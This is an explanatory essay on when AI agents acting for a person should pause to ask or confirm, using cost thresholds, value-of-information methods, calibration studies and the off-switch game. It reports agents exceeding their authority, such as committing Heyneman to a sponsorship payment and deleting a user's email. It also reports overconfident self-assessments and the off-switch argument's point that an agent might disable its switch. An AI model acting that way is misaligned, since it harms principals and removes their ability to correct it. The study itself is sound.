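# When an AI delegate should pause and consult its principal

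## What it means for an AI delegate to consult its principal

An AI delegate is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf, for example by buying things, booking travel, sending messages, writing and running code, or bargaining with a seller. That person, the principal, typically describes a task in a sentence or two and turns to something else. The delegate then faces choices that the instructions didn't cover, and at each one it can either go ahead or stop and consult the principal.

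*AI agents* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, describes how Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a tiny startup in San Francisco, asked an AI agent one evening in January 2026 to get him a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent searched the internet for people connected with the event, texted them, and had a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had got him the speech, but it had also agreed, against his original instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about 31,000 dollars) for a corporate sponsorship. When he told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him from the event, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros just to attend.

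Other coverage adds little about the deal. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* retells the Times story with a rounder figure of 30,000 dollars. *An entrepreneur's 13 hours in Davos jail* (Hoffman, 2026), an interview with Heyneman from that same week about his night in Swiss police custody, places him in Davos but doesn't mention the agent. None of the three accounts quotes his instructions to the agent, so it's unclear how explicitly he had ruled out spending money. Andrew Lee, whose company built the software Heyneman used, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. At Davos, an instruction to get on stage could easily conflict with an instruction not to pay for it. However clear the instructions were, messaging Heyneman before accepting would only have meant some lost sleep for him or a few hours' wait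 for the businessman.

### Principal, authority, commitment

The principal is the person or organization that an AI delegate (from here on, "agent") acts for. Some developers use "principal" more broadly. Anthropic, for instance, counts itself among the principals of its model Claude, along with the operators who build products on it and the end users. In the cases that follow, the principal is the person who handed over the task and will live with the result.

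An agent's authority is the set of actions that its principal has allowed it to take. A principal can keep that set small from the start. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a bad purchase that could have been prevented if the user had never delegated purchasing authority, or if the company deploying the system had blocked it from acting without explicit approval.

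A commitment is an action that creates an obligation or a cost for the principal, such as placing an order or accepting an offer. Searching the web for contacts or asking a businessman the price of a slot doesn't commit Heyneman to anything. Agreeing to pay 24,000 francs does, although the published accounts leave open whether he legally owed the money. Some commitments are reversible, meaning the principal can undo them afterwards, though this may cost anywhere from almost nothing to nearly as much as the mistake itself.

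An agent escalates when it passes a decision to its principal. The two main forms of escalation are clarification, where the agent asks what the principal wants, and confirmation, where it asks the principal to approve a specific action before the agent takes it.

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to buy 40 office chairs for at most 8,000 euros by the end of the month. Two models, A and B, fit the request. Based on the information it has, the agent is 80% sure that she wants A. Asking her costs 10 euros, the value of the time she spends reading the question, thinking about it and getting back to her own work.

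### What the agent can do besides asking

Going ahead and asking are the obvious choices, but the agent has more room than that:

- It can act: order 40 of model A and close the task.
- It can act and report: place the order, then tell her at once what it bought and until when she can cancel.
- It can look for the answer itself, for example in last year's invoices, which may show which model the office already has.
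- It can ask for clarification: does she want A or B?
- It can ask for confirmation: here is the finished order for 40 of model A, shall it go out?
- It can decline: place no order and tell her why, perhaps because every seller wants more than 8,000 euros.

Reporting afterwards is useful only if the principal can still act on the report. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) argues that acting directly may be best either when the assistant is certain enough of the user's intent or when the user can easily correct it afterwards. So being 80% sure of what the principal wants can be enough to justify an order that the shop will cancel for free, but not one that it won't.

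Looking for the answer first saves her 10 euros, and it also helps because the principal doesn't always know the answer. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, an agent asks which year the user means. All four simulated users answer 2025 or 2026, but the website has data for 2024, and all four attempts fail. If the agent had checked the site before asking, it would at least have found the year that had data.

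Clarification and confirmation catch different mistakes. If the office manager answers "model A", she has settled the model but still hasn't seen the seller, the delivery date or the return terms. A confirmation shows her the whole order, but only after the agent has made its choices, and she has to notice what is wrong with it. A question about his budget at the start might have saved Heyneman, and so might a request for approval just before the agent accepted. Agents seem to confirm largely when someone has told them to. In *PersonaCUABench*, on tasks that change something rather than look something up, agents asked in 78% of cases where the user had said they wanted to review first, mostly to confirm. Agents asked in 16% of cases where the user had told them to act.

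Declining ends all or part of a task, while asking a question lets the task continue, even though declining can look like a cautious version of asking. *AgentAbstain* (2026) accordingly treats research on when a model should ask as separate from research on when it should refuse. If the delegate asks the office manager a question, she only has to send a short reply to get her chairs, but if it refuses, she has to find another way to get them.

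An agent can also do part of the job. It could fill the shopping basket with model A and leave the payment to her, or get quotes for both models. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research recommended this approach in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). One of his twelve principles for software that shares the initiative with its user is to prefer doing less, but doing it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain. His test system, LookOut, read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

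LookOut chose whether to do nothing, ask, or go ahead based on how likely it was that the user wanted an appointment. Computer scientists then studied the problem in agents that work in teams with people, as part of research on adjustable autonomy (systems that vary how much they decide for themselves). For a language-model agent, asking is now one of the actions the model can choose. In the experiments in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the model calls a tool named "ask_user" with a question, much as it would call a search engine with a query.

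### Why a spending limit doesn't settle the matter

Giving an agent a budget of 8,000 euros and blocking any spending above that does not remove most of its need to consult its principal.

A cap that the software enforces would have stopped the 24,000 francs, but it settles only how much the agent may spend. With 8,000 euros for forty chairs, the agent may buy any model under 200 euros a chair, in any colour, from any seller, with any delivery date before the end of the month. If the office manager wanted A and gets forty of B, she has the wrong chairs even though the agent stayed within its authority. The agent could also obey her to the letter and still waste money, by spending 7,990 euros when 6,000 would have bought equally good chairs.

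Heyneman told Hoffman that he had paid 1,800 euros for a roundtable in Davos that week. So he was willing to pay for the right event at the right price, but an agent could not have identified those events from any single number.

The agent can't ask about everything the budget leaves open. She doesn't want a message about which parcel service the shop uses. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects its models to fill in missing details on their own in this kind of work, while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The agent therefore has to separate the details it may fill in from the choices she has a view on.

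*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a prompt for this sorting, which has the model score how much a request leaves open. A score of 0 means that the goal fixes every parameter and has exactly one correct solution. A score of 0.5 means that the user likely has a specific but unstated preference about at least one open choice, so the model would be guessing on their behalf. To tell the two apart, the model has to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with *any* valid option. A user would probably accept any valid parcel service, but not any chair model, because people use a chair for years.

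The test is sensible, but the agent must judge whether its principal has a preference before it can decide whether to ask, and an agent that misjudges her will misjudge that too. As a fallback, the prompt gives the model a warning sign to look for in its own reasoning. If it is picking one of several equally plausible options without a clear basis, the request probably leaves something important open. The prompt also tells the model to consider any parameter left open-ended, which, taken literally, would flag almost every errand.

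### Two ways to get it wrong

MIT Media Lab's *AI agents are here. How much should we let them do?* recalls that in 1995 Pattie Maes, a pioneer of software agents at MIT, was already worried about agents "purchasing something you don't want on your behalf". This is an example of the first error, under-asking, where the agent acts when asking would have been better. The worst form is the unauthorized commitment, as in Davos, but the 40 chairs of the wrong model are also an example. The second error is over-asking, where the agent asks when acting would have been better. Horvitz told designers to consider this burden of bothering a user needlessly.

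Newspapers report cases where an agent should have asked and didn't. The story that The Star reprints also mentions Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta's AI lab, who asked an agent to organise her email and found it deleting thousands of messages. Pointless questions go unreported, but the seconds they waste add up. As requests multiply, people also review them less carefully, so pointless questions eventually weaken the protection that useful ones provide.

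Language-model agents can act even when they haven't been told what the task is. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the task description with the string "xxxx" and let models choose between acting and asking. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, 94.6% of the responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were ordinary actions. The figure was 81.3% in a simulated household and 36.7% in a simulated science lab. The models could still see the history of earlier steps, which sometimes hinted at what to do next, so not all of these actions were blind guesses. But in some responses, the model noted that the task information was missing and then acted anyway.

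Designers who fix one of the two errors tend to run into the other. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe describe this happening in their research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had a software proxy called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for talks. Friday learned from the user's past answers which decisions to leave to the user. The first version waited indefinitely for an answer to each decision it passed on, while colleagues sat in the meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming. So the researchers added a time limit: after five minutes without a reply, Friday decided for itself. Performance improved at first. But when the system ran around the clock, one Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time limit forced it to decide, and another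 volunteered Tambe for a presentation he was unwilling to give.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that the problem was using a fixed rule in either direction, because it ignored how serious a particular mistake would be. Cancelling a meeting with the division director, which Tambe's Friday also did, is much more serious than being late for a routine meeting, but the five-minute limit treated them alike.

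Still, "tend to" is the right strength for the claim. An agent that asks badly can improve on both counts at once, and the agents in *PersonaCUABench* had plenty of room to. Users there left out requirements mostly on tasks that involved finding information. On those tasks only two models asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in 23.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in 11.8%. Across all models and tasks the agents asked 609 questions, of which 24% were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the remaining 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. An agent could drop most of those questions without making one extra mistake, simply by reading the request again, and could spend the user's patience on the gaps instead. (The users in this test were simulated, and real ones may leave out different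 things.)

The agent faces this trade-off once it has read everything available and is still unsure. Suppose it has 100 orders like the one for the chairs, each with an 80% chance of being right, and that this estimate is accurate. If it never asks, about 20 of the orders will be for the wrong model. If it asks every time and the office manager always answers correctly, none will be, but she will have spent 1,000 euros' worth of time on its questions, 800 of it telling the agent to do what it was about to do anyway. The agent can't pick out the 20 questions that matter, because all 100 orders look the same to it. Whether avoiding 20 wrong orders is worth 1,000 euros depends on the consequences for her of a wrong order, which could be a few minutes on the shop's returns page or 40 chairs that nobody will take back.

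## How to decide whether a question is worth asking

Suppose each wrong order costs the office manager 50 euros. An agent that never asks makes 20 mistakes, which cost her 1,000 euros, the same as the 100 questions of an agent that always asks. The agent should therefore ask if a wrong order costs more than 50 euros, and order model A and let her deal with the occasional mistake if it costs less. The same comparison gives a rule for a single order, at any price and any degree of confidence.

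### The escalation threshold

Let p be the probability that the agent's choice is right, w the error cost and c the cost of asking, and assume for now that the principal always answers correctly. If the agent asks, she loses c. If it acts, she loses w with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, which comes to (1 − p)w on average. So asking is cheaper when

c < (1 − p)w, or equivalently p < 1 − c/w.

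An agent should consult its principal when its confidence falls below the escalation threshold, 1 − c/w, where c is the cost of asking and w is the cost of a mistake. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a mistake costs four times as much as a question, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure, whether the question costs ten cents or ten thousand euros.

For the chairs, w depends mostly on the shop's return terms. With free returns, a wrong order might cost the office manager 30 euros' worth of time. A restocking fee could bring that to 300 euros. If the sale is final, she might have to resell the 40 chairs at a loss of 4,000 euros. In each case the agent is 80% sure of A and a question costs 10 euros.

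| Return terms | Error cost | Escalation threshold | Average loss if the agent orders A | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free return | 30 euros | 66.7% | 6 euros | Act |
| Restocking fee | 300 euros | 96.7% | 60 euros | Ask |
| Final sale | 4,000 euros | 99.75% | 800 euros | Ask |

A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" gets some of these cases wrong. When it was 80% sure, the agent would bother her about chairs she could return for free. When it was 95% sure, it would order final-sale chairs without asking, risking an average loss of 200 euros to save her 10.

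The rule is much older than language models. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed pattern-recognition machines that could reject an input, such as a badly printed character, instead of classifying it. Under his reject rule, the machine rejects an input when the probability of the most likely class falls below a fixed level. If correct classifications carry no penalty, that level is one minus the ratio of the penalty for a rejection to the penalty for an error, which is the threshold above.

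DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove the result for an agent that either implements its own prediction or hands the decision to a person. They show that 1 − c/w is the only threshold that minimises the expected cost, provided the agent is calibrated, meaning that it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80%. They also prove that a constant bias raises the cost in whichever direction it points. With the restocking fee, an agent that reports 97% when its true chance is 80% will order without asking. By its own estimate it risks 9 euros to save 10, but it really risks 60. (The thresholds that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured in actual models were all over the place, from 53% to a level that no accuracy could reach.)

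The office manager can make mistakes too. Suppose that 5% of her answers name the wrong model, perhaps because she misreads the message, and that the agent does whatever she tells it. Asking now costs an average of 10 euros plus 5% of w, so the threshold becomes 1 − 0.05 − c/w. With the restocking fee, it drops from 96.7% to 91.7%. An agent that is 94% sure should now go ahead, because acting loses 18 euros on average and asking loses 25. The threshold never rises above 95%, however large w gets, because an agent that is less likely to be wrong than she is can't reduce its errors by following her answers, at least if all she does is name a model.

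People seem to follow something like this rule without doing the algebra. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) predicted that uncertainty would matter most to people when a wrong action has serious consequences. They tested this in two experiments, one on how people reply to questions and another on how people choose between clarifying and acting. They conclude that people tend to ask in proportion to their expected regret, which is how much they stand to lose by acting now instead of with full information. In the restocking fee example, the agent's expected regret is 60 euros.

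### What an answer is worth

The threshold is based on the assumption that asking settles the matter. Many questions settle only part of it, and an agent with several possible questions needs to know which is most worth asking. Decision theorists use a general measure called the value of information, which goes back to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966).

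Write θ for what the principal wants, b(θ) for the probability that the agent gives to each possibility, and U(θ, a) for how good action a is for her if she wants θ. An agent that acts now picks the action with the highest average utility, which gives it

V(b) = maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a).

Now suppose it asks a question q. Each possible answer y would change its beliefs to b_y, and it would then pick the best action under those new beliefs. The value of information is the average result after the answer minus the result of acting now:

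VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y) V(b_y) − V(b).

The agent should ask if VoI(q) is greater than c.

With the restocking fee, acting now loses 60 euros on average. A perfect answer eliminates that loss, so it is worth 60 euros. Statisticians call this amount the expected value of perfect information. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) describes it as the price a decision-maker should be willing to pay to learn the truth. An imperfect answer on the same matter can't be worth more, so the agent can rule out any question that costs more than this amount. With free returns, even a perfect answer is worth only 6 euros, so a question that costs 10 euros isn't worth asking, however it is phrased.

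Suppose the office manager is away and the agent can ask a colleague of hers, who names the right model 90% of the time. There are two cases:

- The colleague says A, which happens 74% of the time. The agent becomes 97.3% sure of A and orders it.
- The colleague says B, which happens 26% of the time. The agent is now 69.2% sure of B, so it switches and orders B.

Either way, the agent follows the colleague and is wrong 10% of the time, for an average loss of 30 euros. The answer is therefore worth 30 euros, and since it costs 10, the agent comes out 20 euros ahead.

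A newer colleague is right only 80% of the time. If he says A, the agent orders A, as it would have done anyway. If he says B, his answer exactly offsets the agent's earlier belief, so the agent now gives each model a 50% chance of being right and gains nothing by switching to B. Neither answer leads to a better order, so the question is worth nothing even if he has plenty of time to answer it.

The same arithmetic applies to looking things up. *ToolGate* (2026) treats a model's decision whether to call a tool as a value-of-information problem. Suppose last year's invoices are as reliable as the first colleague and checking them costs almost nothing. If they point to A, the agent is 97.3% sure, just above the 96.7% threshold, so it can order without asking the office manager. If they point to B, it is only 69.2% sure and should ask her. If she always answers correctly, the average loss falls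 from 10 euros to 8.60. The saving is small, but the agent now asks her about one order in four instead of every order.

### Less uncertainty, same decision

The newer colleague's answer does reduce the agent's uncertainty, even though it doesn't improve the order. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, with one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certainty. At 80%, the agent has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the model, and after hearing from the colleague it has 0.54 on average, a quarter less.

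An agent that tries to learn as much as possible can therefore choose the wrong question. Suppose the chairs could arrive on Tuesday or Thursday, and the agent has no idea which day the office manager would choose. Asking her would remove one bit of uncertainty, more than asking which model she wants. But if either day suits her, knowing her choice of day is worth nothing, while knowing the model is worth 60 euros. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* points out that information has value only when it could change which action the agent should take.

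*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* nonetheless proposes training that rewards an agent for asking questions that reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal. This approach is convenient because nobody has to specify how bad a mistake would be. It also works well when every remaining uncertainty matters about equally, as when the agent must identify one account out of many before it can do anything.

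*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* compares asking questions to improve the final result with asking them to reduce uncertainty. Its system, REVOIR, estimates how much an answer would improve the result. One comparison system used the same underlying method but chose questions for the information they would yield, and another kept asking until its uncertainty had fallen far enough. On ambiguous factual questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini as the model, these systems gave answers of similar quality to REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

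REVOIR also counts what the agent learns when a user corrects its answer. In a further test with a small Llama model, the researchers let users send corrections. REVOIR then needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more.

### An algorithm that puts a price on each question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the formula into a procedure that a language model can run while it works, without any further training. It goes like this:

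1. The model considers a list of things the user might want and gives each a probability.
2. It proposes a few closed questions, yes/no or multiple choice, so that the possible answers form a short list.
3. For each question, it predicts what the user would answer under each possibility. Combined with the probabilities from step 1, this shows how likely each answer is.
4. It adds each imagined answer to the conversation in turn and states its probabilities afresh.
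5. The program works out how good the best action would be after each answer, takes the average, and subtracts the value of acting now and the price of the question.
6. If the best question still comes out above zero, the agent asks it, records the real answer and starts again. Otherwise it commits to the best action it has. It also commits once it reaches a maximum number of questions.

They tested this on four tasks. In the first, the agent guesses an animal out of 100 by asking yes/no questions, and a correct guess earns 1 point. In the second, it starts from real conversations between doctors and patients and diagnoses a patient with one of 15 diseases, and a correct diagnosis earns 10 points. In the third, it sees which flights a traveller chose in five earlier rounds and picks one of three new flights. The fourth uses WebShop, the simulated online shop, with details such as size and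 colour deleted from the instructions.

For comparison, Dong and colleagues ran the same models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both from 2025), with four simpler policies: never ask, always ask a set number of questions, ask when the model decides to, and ask until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold such as 90%.

With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14 on the two guessing games combined, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. A perfect score before the penalty would be 20. On flights, the method scored 0.35 with about one and a half questions per trip, while always asking three questions scored 0.32. On WebShop, it tied with the best confidence threshold at 0.60.

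Dong and colleagues report that their method equalled or beat the best baseline in 18 of 20 conditions. That count looks too high, because the method lost in five. In the guessing games with GPT-4.1 at the lower penalty for asking, it scored 14.14, while always asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.40. On WebShop with GPT-4.1 at a penalty of 0.05, it scored 0.52, while never asking scored 0.54. It also lost there with Gemini, scoring 0.50 against 0.51 for a confidence threshold. In the guessing games with Gemini, it lost by 1.38 to 2.28 at a penalty of 0.10 and by −0.96 to 0 at 0.20. Its largest lead in the same series was 1.36 points, with Gemini at 0.05. Three of the five losses were narrow, and the comparison favours the baselines, because Dong and colleagues tried several settings for each baseline and used the best, while their own method had no setting to tune.

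The defeat at 0.20 matters more than its size suggests, because the winning policy never asked anything. An agent with accurate estimates can't do worse than that policy on average, since it can always choose not to ask. An agent therefore loses to it only by overvaluing its questions or through bad luck. GPT-4.1 also reacted weakly to the penalty for asking in the animal game, going from 11.80 questions per game to 11.46 when the penalty rose fivefold. On flights it cut back more, from 1.49 to 0.82.

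Two hand-picked games illustrate what the method adds to a plain confidence threshold, though they don't prove much. Both used a penalty of 0.05 per question. In the animal game, the method stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, while the 90% threshold took 17 questions to reach the same answer. In the medical game, the threshold stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The method continued to question 13 and changed the diagnosis to constipation.

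The alpaca game also shows the limits of the formula 1 − c/w. With a penalty of 0.05 points per question and 1 point at stake, the formula gives a threshold of 95%, yet the method stopped asking when the model's own confidence estimate was 55%. The formula assumes that one question reveals the whole answer, which no yes/no question about an animal does. An agent can therefore be far below the threshold even when no remaining question is worth the penalty.

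### Questions about the blanks in a form

An agent typically places an order by calling a software function, which works like a form with named fields that each accept certain values. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) use these forms to calculate a question's value. Their agent lists the possible ways to complete the form, treating all allowed values as equally likely for any field the user has left open. A question's value is how much it raises the probability that the agent's best completed form is exactly the one the user wants.

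Suppose the shop's order form has two open fields, the model (A or B) and the delivery slot (one of four). That makes eight possible forms, all treated as equally likely, so a guess has a 1/8 chance of being right. Learning the model would raise this to 1/4, and learning the slot would raise it to 1/2. The agent would therefore ask about the slot first, even if the office manager doesn't care when the chairs come. Every wrong field counts the same, so the calculation treats forty unwanted chairs as no worse than a delivery on the wrong afternoon. It also gives each model a 50% probability, even if the agent is 80% confident in A.

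The first question about a field carries no penalty, and each further question about the same field carries a larger penalty than the last. This discourages repeated questions but doesn't account for the time the user spends on the first one. The agent stops asking when its best completed form is likely enough to be right, when the best remaining question adds too little, or when it reaches a limit.

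Suri and colleagues tested the agent on ClarifyBench, a set of 716 tasks involving documents, vehicles, stocks, travel and files. On ambiguous requests with GPT-4o, 59.7% of its tool calls were right in every field, compared with 55.7% for the best alternative, and it asked 1.39 questions per task instead of 2.56. Penalizing repeated questions cut their number by 18% to 27% and changed the quality of the results by less than 3%, so even a crude penalty gets rid of many useless questions. But on requests that left nothing out, the agent still asked 1.08 questions per task. A penalty for the first question might have prevented some of those.

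### Where the numbers come from

All of these methods require a value for how bad a mistake would be, and in the experiments the researchers choose that value. Dong and colleagues set a diagnosis at ten times the value of an animal. The office manager won't specify such values when she asks for chairs, so the agent has to guess them.

However, a rough guess is often enough. At 80% confidence and 10 euros per question, the decision changes only when w crosses 50 euros. The agent needs to notice the restocking fee in the shop's terms, but it needn't work out whether the fee would cost her 280 euros or 350. The cost of asking is harder to look up. Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question, which they call a first approximation, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju likewise assume known, fixed costs. Neither accounts for delay or for other agents competing for the same person's attention.

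The probabilities are a bigger worry, because they also come from the model. Suppose the agent is 80% sure of A and considers asking the office manager which floor the chairs are for. It predicts that it would be 90% sure of A if she said the second floor, and also 90% sure if she said the third. By the formula, the question halves the risk and is worth 30 euros. But if every possible answer would leave the agent at 90%, it should be at 90% already. For its beliefs to be coherent, the average of its probabilities after each answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, must equal its probability now. The formula therefore puts a value of 30 euros on a worthless question, and the agent would bother the office manager needlessly.

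The procedure of Dong and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because the model generates new probabilities after each imagined answer instead of calculating them from the old ones. The researchers checked how often the model's top guess was right at each level of confidence. Confidence matched accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diagnoses, where more is at stake. This check is useful, but a model could pass it and still update its probabilities incoherently.

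Most of the users in these experiments are simulated. Suri and colleagues had a language model play the user, and so did REVOIR. REVOIR tested its agent with a different simulated user from the one the agent imagined, and human annotators agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 decisions about whether to accept an answer. A simulated user has no other work to do, so these simulations don't measure how much an interruption burdens a person. REVOIR calls tests with real users an important next step.

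These methods also look only one question ahead, which REVOIR's designers themselves describe as "myopic". This can make an agent act too soon. Suppose B, a taller chair with soft castors, is right only if the chairs are for high desks *and* will stand on a hard floor. The agent puts each of these at 45%, independently, so B is right about 20% of the time. If it asks about the desks and hears that they are high, B is still only 45% likely, and it orders A anyway. The same goes for asking about the floor. Each question on its own is worth nothing, so the agent asks neither and loses about 60 euros on average. An agent that planned two questions ahead would ask about the desks and then, only if they are high, about the floor. That would cost about 14.50 euros on average and always lead to the right chair. (It could also just ask "A or B?", if the office manager knows the models. The trap is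 worst when she knows the facts and only the agent knows what they imply.)

The agent also can't easily tell afterwards whether a question was worth asking. *ToolGate* notes that a single run doesn't reveal the exact value of information from a tool call, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the call. Similarly, if the principal gives the answer the agent would have chosen anyway, that is evidence that the agent would have been right without asking, but the question may still have been worth asking given what the agent knew at the time.

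### Why an uncertain agent has a reason to defer

So far, the agent asks because its designer has told it to compare the downsides of asking and not asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same mathematics to examine a more basic question, whether a machine that rationally pursues its objective would let a person switch it off. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off.

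In their game, a robot is considering an action. It can act without consulting the human, tell her what it intends and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she can approve the action or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

In the office example, this means asking the manager to confirm the order. Suppose the right chairs are worth 100 euros to her, the wrong ones cost her 300, and the agent is 80% sure its order is right. Ordering nothing is worth zero, and ordering at once is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 euros on average. If the agent shows her the order first and she approves it only when it is right, the average rises to 0.8 × 100 = 80 euros. Deferring to her therefore gains 60 euros over ordering at once. The perfect answer earlier gained the same amount, because her veto prevents the same loss.

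Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. If the human always decides in her own interest, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision, and it does strictly better if it thinks its action could turn out either good or bad for her. By waiting, the robot learns which it is, because she switches the robot off if the action would be bad for her. They point out that this parallels a standard theorem about the value of information, that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

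In the game, the robot loses nothing by waiting for its principal, so even a tiny doubt is enough to make it defer. An office manager with 10 euros' worth of time at stake would find such an agent unbearable. When asking has a downside, the agent should defer only if the gain outweighs it, so the threshold applies again.

The result also weakens when the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which had better not offer the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the gain from deferring is

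σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and E[π′] is the average rate at which this probability rises as the action gets better for her. Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring helps the robot when it is very unsure and she is discerning, but hurts it when it has a strong view and she is likely to overrule it almost at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, on the grounds that bell curves and simple error rates are usually unrealistic.

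Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making an agent very unsure of everything makes it less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of options it has. In their simulations, the agent helped people most when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted.

The main objection to the off-switch argument appears in the paper's own conclusion. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's *only* source of information about what she wants. If there are other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself. The office manager would want a mild version of this for chairs, where the agent reads the invoices and leaves her alone, but for an off switch it is the behaviour the argument was supposed to rule out. The agent defers only while it has doubts that the human can resolve, so an agent that is confidently wrong won't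 defer. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) similarly find that an AI system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) gives the agent a different reason to ask. It generalises the off-switch game to a longer series of decisions in which an AI system either acts or defers to oversight. The incentive to defer comes from rewards the system has learned and doesn't require uncertainty about what the human wants. The agent could therefore keep asking after it had become certain, but whether it did would depend on someone getting the rewards right.

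## Signals of uncertainty and how far they can be trusted

The agent in the chair example was 80% sure that the office manager wanted model A, and every later decision depended on this number. Language models don't display such a probability directly, so designers have to estimate it from what the model writes, its internal scores or its past record.

### Where the 80% could come from

The simplest method is to have the model state how sure it is, from 0 to 100, next to each answer. This can be done with any model, and some models' ratings are fairly accurate on exam-style questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average. GPT-5 did about as well, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was off by 34 points.

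Models do much worse when they judge a long piece of work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models from late 2025 attempt 100 programming tasks in large codebases. A second copy of each model then reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of its solutions were correct. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work began, because it saw that the task depended on a setting whose exact name it couldn't look up. After seeing a plausible solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

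A model that can withhold answers doesn't necessarily withhold the wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gave models factual questions and, in a second phase, the option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 85% of the questions it had got wrong, but also on 65% of those it had got right. For Gemma 4 31B, with its reasoning mode off, the figures were 17% and 14%.

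Designers can also read the model's token probabilities instead of asking the model. A model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sentence. Longer sentences therefore score lower than shorter ones that mean the same thing. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, avoided this by listing the options as a multiple-choice question, so that the model only had to produce one letter. But models can favor particular letters. GPT-3.5, for example, favored D and E over A and B. Most companies that sell access to their models also don't reveal token probabilities, as *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* points out.

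The remaining option is to run the same request many times and count how often each answer comes up. If 16 of 20 runs choose model A, the estimated probability that A is correct is 80%. This takes 20 times as much computation at every step where the agent might ask. It also measures how consistent the agent is, which isn't the same as how often it is right. When Ren and colleagues ran 20 prompts with varying examples, in some cases no run picked the correct option, so the method gave that option a probability of zero.

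### A bad number can still sort the orders

An overconfident agent may still be more confident about the things it gets right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After an audit, 87 of them counted. The model predicted that it would settle 61.7% of these, but it settled nine, or 10.3%. However, it settled about 5% of the conjectures it had given less than a 70% chance, and three of the eight it had given an 80% to 89% chance. When one settled conjecture was compared with one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had the higher prediction about 71% of the time.

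If an agent's confidence estimates rank its work correctly but are too high or too low, the designer can correct them using past results. For example, the designer records how often the agent was right when it claimed 90% confidence, then uses that rate instead of the claim. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2-Codex, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 42 percentage points to 1. But the original estimates were higher for a success than for a failure only 58% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Correcting such estimates mostly moves them all towards the average success rate.

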